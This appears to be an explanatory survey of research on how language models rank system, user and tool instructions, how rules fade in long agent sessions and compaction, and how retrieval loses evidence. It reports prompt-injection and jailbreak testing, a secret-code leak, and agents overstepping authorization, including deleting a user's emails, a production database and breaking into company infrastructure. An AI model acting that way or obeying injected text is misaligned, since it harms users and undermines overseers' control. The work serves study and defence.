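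Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models, paid bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against the trained version. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained version worked, but the attackers made about 52 per task. In another test, the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against it. The attacking model's success rate started low and rose during training.

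How far the training generalises depends partly on the kinds of conflict in the examples. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (October 2026) distinguish goals, which state what to accomplish, from constraints, which limit how to do it. They found that OpenAI's training set and a similar one from NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, so they generated 9,544 examples. In a typical case, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user tells it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. To follow either instruction, the model has to treat the other as data.

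Almost nobody would ask for this in practice, but training on it helped with realistic conflicts. Chen and colleagues divided each model's performance under conflict by its performance on the same task without a conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, two small open models. They did not test against attackers who adapt to the model, so the gains may be smaller in that case.

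A developer with access to the logits can also use a decoding method that favours the system prompt. On most hosted models, though, the company's training alone determines the system prompt's priority.

### An early test with contradictory format rules

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, measured that priority by giving models contradictory instructions. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible rules that ordinary code can check. One pair, for example, was to write in English and to write in French, and another was to use at least 300 words and to use fewer than 50. They tested each pair both ways, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, which made 1,200 conflicts.

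The six models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. When given only one rule, they obeyed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the average share of answers that satisfied the system prompt's rule ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

Every model's average was below the 50% that a model could score while ignoring roles. Each rule appeared in the system prompt half the time, so a model that always wrote in lowercase would satisfy the system prompt in half of the conflicts over capital letters. The averages were lower partly because many answers satisfied neither rule.

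Many models had strong leanings of this kind. All six preferred lowercase to capitals, answers of ten or more sentences to short ones, and omitting keywords to including them. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favouring answers under 50 words and the small Llama answers over 300. These leanings are priors, in the sense used in the previous section, and the system label was often too weak to overcome them.

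Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the plainly worded tasks from 47.0% to 63.8%. Numbering the two rules and stating which one to prefer produced a larger improvement in most models. GPT-4o followed the preferred rule 71.4% of the time when this guidance was in the system prompt and 75.1% of the time when it was in the user's message. The other five models also did better with the guidance in the user's message. These results suggest that the system role carried little authority of its own.

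GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, showed some effect of that training. In the few answers where they pointed out the conflict between the system prompt's rule and the user's, they almost never followed the user's rule. But about half of those answers followed neither rule.

### How often newer models comply

By 2026, some models did far better. In July, the security firm HiddenLayer released a broader test, *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). It ran 32 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, five times through 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In 499 of these, a user's request contradicts the system prompt. In the other 1,824, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a product description, contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. Code checks whether the model passed, with help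 from a judge model where the rule concerns meaning. People also labelled 300 of the responses, and the judge's pass or fail decisions matched their labels on all of them.

Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when users contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when tool text contradicted the user. On similar tasks without a conflict, it averaged 96.6% and 98.3% respectively, so the conflict, rather than task difficulty, caused most of the failures.

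| Model | System prompt kept against user | User's request kept against tool text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |
| Mean of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% | 77.1% |

Good results in one column don't guarantee good results in the other. Grok 4.20 with reasoning followed the system prompt 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions in tool text only 61.2% of the time. A developer whose agent reads web pages or email therefore learns little from a test in which only users try to override the system prompt.

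Results for individual rules also varied widely around the average. Instructions in tool text changed what models wrote much more often than what they did. Models left other customers' support tickets open in 94.0% of the tests where tool text included an instruction to close them. But they kept to the expected format, for instance by not switching language or appending unrelated text, in only 49.8% of the tests of that rule. When the text included an instruction to misreport the tool's information, models still reported the information faithfully in 45.4% of tests. A developer who checks only for unauthorised actions would miss these failures, even though a false answer can do as much damage as a wrong tool call.

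A complete ban on tool calls was one of the system prompt rules that models obeyed least. They obeyed it 53.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a ban on all tools except one and 89.5% for a ban on a single tool. McCauley and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that training rewards models for using tools to finish a task, and a ban on one tool often leaves another that would work, while a complete ban leaves none. GPT 5.4 obeyed all three kinds of ban every time. With any model, a developer can prevent tool calls by not connecting the tools.

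### What a perfect score shows

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted conflicting tool text in every category, which amounts to about 9,120 tests (1,824 conflicts, five runs each) without a failure. If the tests were independent and the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. For 9,120 tests, this rules out a failure rate above about one in 3,000 with 95% confidence.

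However, the tests aren't independent. The five runs repeat the same 1,824 conflicts, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 600. Those conflicts come from templates for only 28 types. For predicting how the model would handle a new type, the evidence is closer to 28 successes out of 28, which is compatible with failure on as many as one type in ten.

The calculation also assumes that future inputs resemble the test. Each conflict involved a single user request, so the test doesn't cover instructions that lose influence over a long task. McCauley and colleagues also can't rule out that companies had trained their models against similar behaviour. Finally, the conflicting text was fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model, and results on fixed and adaptive tests can differ. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections,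 which are attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads, but the hired attackers still beat it on 11.7% of their own, different tasks.

A perfect score on one rule does not carry over to other rules or releases. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to break system prompt restrictions on its tools, it obeyed the restrictions 81.6% of the time. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, improved from 93.1% to 97.5% at following the system prompt but fell from 100.0% to 97.0% on tool text.

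A model could also pass by refusing to do anything, which would make a high score worthless. McCauley and colleagues checked for this by examining 10,000 successful responses to tool text from all the models. The model had completed the user's task in 79% of them and done most of it in another 17%, so in most cases it had ignored the stray instruction and carried on with the task.

### How much the wording matters

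McCauley and colleagues also tested different wordings of the same rules. On 99 conflicts between users and the system prompt, mean compliance was 78.3% when the rule was stated plainly. Adding a few sentences that ruled out workarounds and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance to 93.2%, cutting failures from 21.7% to 6.8%. Qwen 3 235B's compliance rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

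A third version also told the model exactly how to phrase its refusal, and mean compliance fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B's rose again, to 82.0%. To pass, a response now had to keep the original rule and also give the scripted refusal, so a model that declined in its own words failed. The lower mean therefore doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. A developer who sees such a drop would have to score the two requirements separately to find out whether they did.

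Warnings about tool text helped less, and their effect varied far more between models. Mean compliance was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at around 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova only to 35.2%. Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5% throughout. A developer could not have predicted from the starting scores which of these models the warning would help.

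The user's wording also affects compliance, even when the user isn't trying to break a rule. If the system prompt forbids the word "example", a user can conflict with it directly, by asking the model to output the word, or indirectly, by asking for a couple of examples. Mean compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% when requests were direct and 83.1% when they were indirect. The difference was larger for some models, including Grok 4.20 with reasoning, whose compliance fell from 96.3% to 86.3%. An indirect request doesn't signal that it conflicts with a rule, so the model has to detect the conflict unprompted.

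These results are a problem for governments, which have begun to treat system prompts as something they can inspect and regulate. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers that make claims about what system prompts achieve, and found contradictory claims on fairly basic questions, such as whether a prompt can reliably align a model with stated values. It also examined a US executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which identify system prompts as something to govern. A published prompt shows what the developer wanted, but two models given the same prompt can behave as differently as Grok and Nova did. The paper warns that regulating the text could create a "false sense of control" over the behaviour.

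### Where the failure occurs

A model may break the system prompt's rule because it misses the rule, because it notices the rule and a conflicting instruction but ranks them wrongly, or because it correctly works out which one applies and then writes an answer that breaks it. To separate these cases, Kariyappa and Suh ran three reasoning models on conflicting instructions with known right answers, used code to find the failures, and had another model read the chains of thought to identify the first step that went wrong.

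The most common mistake varied with the model and the task. On format rules, Qwen3.6-35B's main mistake was ranking the instructions wrongly when they were close together, but it increasingly missed the system prompt's rule as more conversation separated them. Wrong ranking was also its main mistake on tests involving protected information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom ranked the instructions wrongly on those tests, and failed mainly because its answers contradicted its own correct reasoning.

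In one such case, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. A user asked for the instructions in a different form. The model's written reasoning included the rule that the answer must not contain the code, but the rewritten instructions in the answer contained it anyway. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning isn't a complete record of what the network computes, so the labels are approximate. Still, the case shows that a developer can't treat correct reasoning as proof of a compliant answer.

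Ranking errors have also had consequences outside benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Drawing on OpenAI's account, Chen and colleagues report that some of the agents took messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

Ordinary software can enforce the ranking of instructions instead of leaving it to the main model. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for everyday conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires JSON, a structured data format, and a user who asks for plain text. The system splits the context into single instructions, labels each with its rank, and uses a small language model to flag pairs that contradict each other. A solver, a program that finds the best solution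 to a set of logical constraints, then picks the instructions to keep. It gives higher ranks so much weight that no number of lower-ranking instructions can outweigh them, and it drops an instruction only if it conflicts with another. The main model then receives a prompt with the chosen instructions and a note about the rejected ones.

The solver always correctly ranks the instructions it receives, but it can't resolve a conflict that the small model failed to flag or stop the main model from ignoring the chosen instructions. Yang and colleagues also trained models to imitate the solver's decisions. This saves time, but the ranking becomes a learned tendency again and is no longer guaranteed.

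Kariyappa and Suh instead had the model check itself. They found that models often detect a conflict when asked about it directly, even if they fail to act on it. Gemma-4-31B, for example, detected a conflict between an English-only rule and a request for French almost every time, including in conversations where it never obeyed the rule. One of their two monitors checks the input for conflicts while the model is writing its answer, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. The other reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a rule. Checking the draft takes longer, but it can also catch answers that contradict correct reasoning.

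The better monitor for each model reduced violations of format rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. When GPT-5.3 was attacked, monitoring reduced violations by 86% if the attacks were fixed in advance and by 45% if they adapted to the defence.

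## Why instructions lose force in long tasks

An agent may read a rule once and then work for hours, adding its own messages, files and tool results to the context. Even if the chance of breaking the rule is the same for each action, at least one failure becomes more likely over hundreds of actions. In a long task, the chance per action can also rise. The model may have many other rules to follow, the rule may be far behind the text the model is working on, or it may forbid the easiest way to finish the job. The rule can also be lost through compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older context with a shorter summary to stay within the model's limit.

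### Many instructions at once

A prompt with six rules is harder to satisfy than one with a single rule, even if the rules don't interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed single rules about code style. It always included a licence notice, indented correctly and documented its functions. It followed the rule on how to write comparisons 99.2% of the time, a line-length limit 86.8% of the time and a rule on the length of variable names 79.4% of the time. If failures are independent, it would follow all six rules in 68% of programs (0.992 × 0.868 × 0.794). When writing prose, GPT-4o never broke a ban on commas but met a rule for a specific character count only 62% of the time, so one badly chosen rule can account for most of the failures.

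A low share of fully compliant answers therefore doesn't show that the model lost track of any instruction. To show that, a tester has to compare how often the model follows an instruction on its own with how often it follows the same instruction among others. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) built a dataset suited to this comparison by removing the original instructions from 538 queries and attaching ten new ones to each. A small Python function checks each new instruction separately.

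### Long instruction files and long sessions

Most lines in a long instruction file are irrelevant to any given output, so the file's length is a separate issue from the number of rules an answer must satisfy. Developers who use coding agents such as Claude Code often advise each other to keep these files short and put the important rules in the right place. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested some of this advice in 1,650 sessions.

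The rule was to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". It is trivial to follow, and code can check whether the model followed it. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions contained the comment. McMillan then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 while varying four features of the files.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
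| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable after correction for multiple comparisons. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, the study can only rule out effects larger than about 6 percentage points. Models often make poorer use of documents in the middle of a long context, but McMillan found no such dip for a rule in the middle of a file.

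The results don't extend to files of several thousand lines. The contradiction was also fairly mild, since the second file banned non-documentation comments inside functions without naming "// @tracked". A more direct contradiction might have had an effect.

The task mattered far more than the layout of the files. Sonnet added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building an analytics dashboard but to 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. McMillan warns against concluding that changing old code is harder than writing new code, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

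Within sessions, the odds of compliance also fell by an average of about 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, a model that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 63% by its sixteenth function. McMillan noticed this decline while examining the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. It also varied by task, with a steep decline on the dashboard and no overall decline when the agent added a login system.

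Distance from the rule can't fully explain this. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files, which hold reusable parts of the interface, fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. It stayed high in page and layout files, although the rule was getting further away there too. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, which is early if distance is the cause. The number of turns the agent took was also a weak predictor of compliance once McMillan accounted for the task.

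One possible cause is that the agent copies its own earlier output. Functions it wrote without the comment act as examples of leaving it out, just as examples in a prompt can outweigh an instruction. After the first omission, compliance in the affected sessions was 55.0%. That fits this explanation, but those sessions may have been harder from the start, and McMillan leaves the cause open.

Every session also contained only one request, so the study doesn't cover long conversations with a user. Distance does appear to matter in those conversations for some models, as it did for Qwen3.6-35B in Kariyappa and Suh's tests.

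### Competition from the goal of the task

Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and sometimes the easiest way to finish is to do something the user never authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents do this. It expands 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' authorization into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure. Each task defines the request, what counts as completing it, and one or more unauthorized actions. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

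The test environment lets the agent complete the task properly and doesn't block the unauthorized action. A simulated user answers questions and refuses unauthorized proposals, but never intervenes unprompted. The researchers ran every task on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They tested each model at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that supplies the tools and runs the loop), for a total of 6,864 runs. A judge model checked the runs for unauthorized actions, and its verdicts matched a person's on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

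Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's framework. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The framework mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

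On matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under attacks. The ordinary pressures included a vague request, or a permitted route that took more steps than an unauthorized one. The attacks used a malicious instruction or a forged approval. Defences against prompt injection would not address the ordinary cases, because those cases contain no injected instruction to detect.

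The researchers developed the tasks from known failures and built each one around some pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. They also checked that nothing in a task revealed which action was off limits, so agents often had to infer the limit from the request. The benchmark therefore covers more than disobedience to a stated rule. Runs stopped after five minutes or 35 turns, so the results can't show whether overstepping becomes more common over several hours.

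Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But asking may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may make the limit easier to notice, which would lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. Real users may also approve requests out of habit, whereas the researchers instructed the simulated user to refuse every unauthorized proposal.

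Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models in 25,207 runs and found that the more capable ones generally exceeded their authorization more. Each of the 648 tasks offers a permitted but laborious route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but can also open private customer records and search a manager's mailbox.

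| Model | Completed the task | Took an unauthorized action | Completed it without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Part of the explanation is that a model that does little has few chances to take unauthorized actions. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest rate of such actions but completed barely a quarter of the tasks. Cao and colleagues tried to reduce unauthorized actions by putting Qwen3.6-35B in a framework that separates planning from execution. The share of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate in the runs without them also fell, from 94% to 23%.

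Capable models can still complete tasks without overstepping. Ministral-3-14B completed more tasks within its limits than any other model, and at least one of eight models stayed within its limits while completing the task in 86% of the tasks analysed. AuthorizationBench found no link between completing tasks and overstepping, but three of its four models completed about 95% of tasks, so it was unlikely to detect a difference between strong and weak models.

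Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, and they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs, split between Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-3.3-70B, included an unauthorized action. Qwen3.6-35B then had the highest rate of all 13 models, which may partly reflect this selection. In a human check of 20 tasks, only 70% could feasibly be completed by permitted means. Even so, the failures differed by stage. Agents mostly collected excess data in the first half of a run, and expanded the task beyond the request or carried on too long in the second half. A check at the end would come too late to prevent the excess data collection.

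### Rules that compaction drops

Compaction summaries focus on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. A rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" is none of these, so the summary can easily omit it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, then a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

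The increase was 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models already tend to follow the safety norms because of their training, so they depend less on the written rule. Training does not teach them a particular company's spending limit, so when the summary omits it, they have no other source for it.

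Chen also tested whether the length of the context could explain the failures. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it received a summary without the rule, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that agents never crossed their limits with the full context or with a summary that kept those limits, but crossed them in 87% of runs when the summary left them out.

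The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Each condition had only 15 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of surviving rules from 23% to 88%. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it did when the rule came from a user's message, stored memory or a tool result.

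Estimates of how often summaries drop rules differ widely. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 real sessions and found that summaries kept about 81%.

Some of the difference comes from how Wang and colleagues built their chat histories. Each history joined about 128 separate conversations and stated the rule only once, at the start, so a summariser had few cues connecting the rule to what came later. But retention was also low, at most 28.6%, for 126 constraints already present in real coding tasks.

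In the real sessions, compaction lost only 6.2% of the constraints that described product features, which were the largest group, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a missing feature requirement from the half-finished product, but the product contains no trace of a ban on touching a particular folder. The overall figure of 81% therefore overstates how safe compaction is for the rules that limit an agent's behaviour.

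Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary is based on the previous one. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, the first summary dropped about one of the task's three anti-cheating rules on average. If each later summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, less than 30% would remain after three compactions.

Developers can store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. When Chen did this, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues used a model to extract the constraints automatically, which kept over 90% of them and resulted in compliance of 93.4% to 96.3%. Ordinary software can guarantee that a rule stays in the context if the developer has marked it in advance. The model can still violate the rule, whereas a permission check in code would block the action.

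### The case of Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her email agent had deleted messages without her approval. Fortune (2026) reports that she ran the agent on a home computer with OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. In her post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said the deletions happened because her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

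Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave the agent a similar instruction, compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary had described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which would have conflicted with a restated rule.

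The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. She had also tried to remove instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something. Screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 PM, while the agent kept issuing commands. The earlier compaction could not have removed these new orders, so losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going. Perhaps the software didn't pass the orders to the model in time, or perhaps the model received them and didn't follow them.

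Asking an agent why it broke an instruction wouldn't establish the cause. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025. The agent then wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". Server logs can confirm or refute that account of what happened. But when a user asks why it happened, the model generates its answer by continuing the context, as it does with any other text. The context contains no record of the computation behind the earlier action, and after compaction it may not contain the original instruction either. An apology that agrees with the user's accusation is a likely continuation whether or not the accusation is correct. Better evidence would come from the exact context the agent had when it acted,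 and from repeated runs with the missing rule restored, as in Chen's test of GLM-5.1.

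## Retrieval-augmented generation: where evidence is lost between the document and the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can lose evidence before the model reads it, much as compaction can remove a rule from the context before the model acts on it. In RAG, the model reads only the few passages that a search program picks from the document collection. Even when these include the right passage, the model may misread it or leave it out of the answer.

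### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "Can I return headphones I opened three weeks ago?" The shop accepts returns within 30 days, but a later page of its returns policy excludes opened headphones unless they are faulty, so the right answer is no.

Before customers ask questions, software splits the shop's documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. In this case, it puts the 30-day rule in one passage and the exception in another, and nothing in the first passage indicates that an exception exists.

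An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. One vector represents the whole passage, so a sentence about headphones in a long list of exclusions may have little effect on the vector.

When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the software compares *q* with the vector *d* of every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

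$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator divides that sum by the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how alike two texts are, not whether a passage is true, current or applicable. Last year's returns policy may score as high as this year's, and a product page about headphones may score higher than either.

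Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools. They asked one tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, in which another judge wrote the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the name "Luther".

The software places only the top few passages, say five, in the context. If the headphone exception ranks sixth, it never reaches the model. The model may well then answer that the customer has nine days left to return the headphones, and it can even link to the 30-day rule, which is genuine.

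### What a single vector cannot rank

Search with one vector per passage also has a geometric limit. If each vector has only two entries, each passage is a point on a circle. A question is also a point on the circle, and the two passages closest to it are always neighbours. If four passages A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order, a search can never return A and C as the top two, even if a user needs exactly those. With three entries, the points lie on a sphere, where four passages can be arranged so that every pair is available.

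Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Take *n* passages with vectors of length 1 and *d* entries each. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* passages, some question should return exactly that set, with each member scoring at least 2*γ* above every passage outside it. Then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

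The proof bounds how many question vectors fit in the space. Question vectors for two different sets must be at least 2*γ* apart, because each question must favour a passage that the other must rank lower. Balls of radius *γ* around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + *γ*. The number of small balls can't exceed the large ball's volume divided by a small ball's volume, which is (1 + 1/*γ*) to the power *d*.

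With *γ* = 0.1, a system that can return any 1,000 passages out of a million needs at least 3,296 entries per vector. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. But a RAG system usually retrieves only a handful of passages. To return any five out of a million, the same formula gives a minimum of only 27 entries, so the theorem alone can't explain why ordinary searches miss relevant passages.

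Real embedding models perform far below the theorem's upper bound. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes. Its 1,000 questions ask "who likes X", and each has two matching profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the matching profiles in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 profiles, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the matching profiles in its top two results.

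The weakness seems to lie in how these embedding models compress text into one vector. Geometry isn't the main obstacle in the small version. When the researchers set the vectors directly, with no text to represent, 12 entries per vector were enough for all 46 profiles, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. Training an embedding model on similar questions raised the share of right profiles in its top ten only from near zero to 2.8%. The theorem sets a further limit that larger collections and broader requests will reach.

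Other kinds of search have different weaknesses. BM25, a standard keyword method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. A language model can also rerank candidate passages by reading them together with the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly. Reading a whole collection this way takes too much computation for most systems, so developers usually rerank only the results of a less demanding search. Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

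### An illustrative error budget

Losses at different steps add up, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the search retrieves the evidence for 90% of questions, and the model uses it correctly in 95% of those cases and answers wrongly in the rest. When the evidence is missing, the model guesses wrongly 60% of the time and otherwise abstains. It then answers 85.5% of all questions correctly (0.90 × 0.95), abstains on 4% (0.10 × 0.40) and answers 10.5% wrongly. Of that 10.5%, 4.5 points come from misused evidence and 6 from guesses.

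The table shows the effect of halving each kind of failure in turn.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.50% | 10.50% | 4.00% |
| Evidence missing half as often (retrieved 95% of the time) | 90.25% | 7.75% | 2.00% |
| Evidence misused half as often (used correctly 97.5% of the time) | 87.75% | 8.25% | 4.00% |
| Half as many guesses (30% when evidence is missing) | 85.50% | 7.50% | 7.00% |

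Improving retrieval adds the most right answers. Reducing guessing prevents slightly more wrong answers than improving retrieval does, but leaves more questions unanswered. A shop might prefer better retrieval, while a lawyer who would have to defend a wrong answer in court might prefer less guessing. Improving the model's reading helps least here because the example assumes that it already reads well.

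The budget also applies only when one passage is enough to answer the question. If an answer needs two passages and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it will find both for 81% of questions. If an answer needs four, it will find all of them for 66%.

### When the right passage is in the context

A retrieved passage can reach the model and still have no effect on the answer. One early explanation was the passage's position in the context. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information best when it was near the start or end of a long context and worst when it was in the middle.

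Newer models are less prone to missing evidence in the middle of a context, at least on easy tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in the test on 46 profiles, even though the questions covered nearly every possible pair of profiles and would have exposed a weakness in the middle. McMillan's study of coding agents likewise found that agents followed a rule no less often when it was in the middle of an instruction file. But both tests used fairly short texts and required little more than looking something up or copying a comment. A developer with a much longer context can check for the problem by moving a passage to different places and comparing the answers.

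Irrelevant passages can also distract the model, especially if they resemble the right one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence, including an experiment that added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and studies in which unrelated passages misled models. Supplying more passages makes it more likely that the evidence is present, but also adds more text that only looks relevant.

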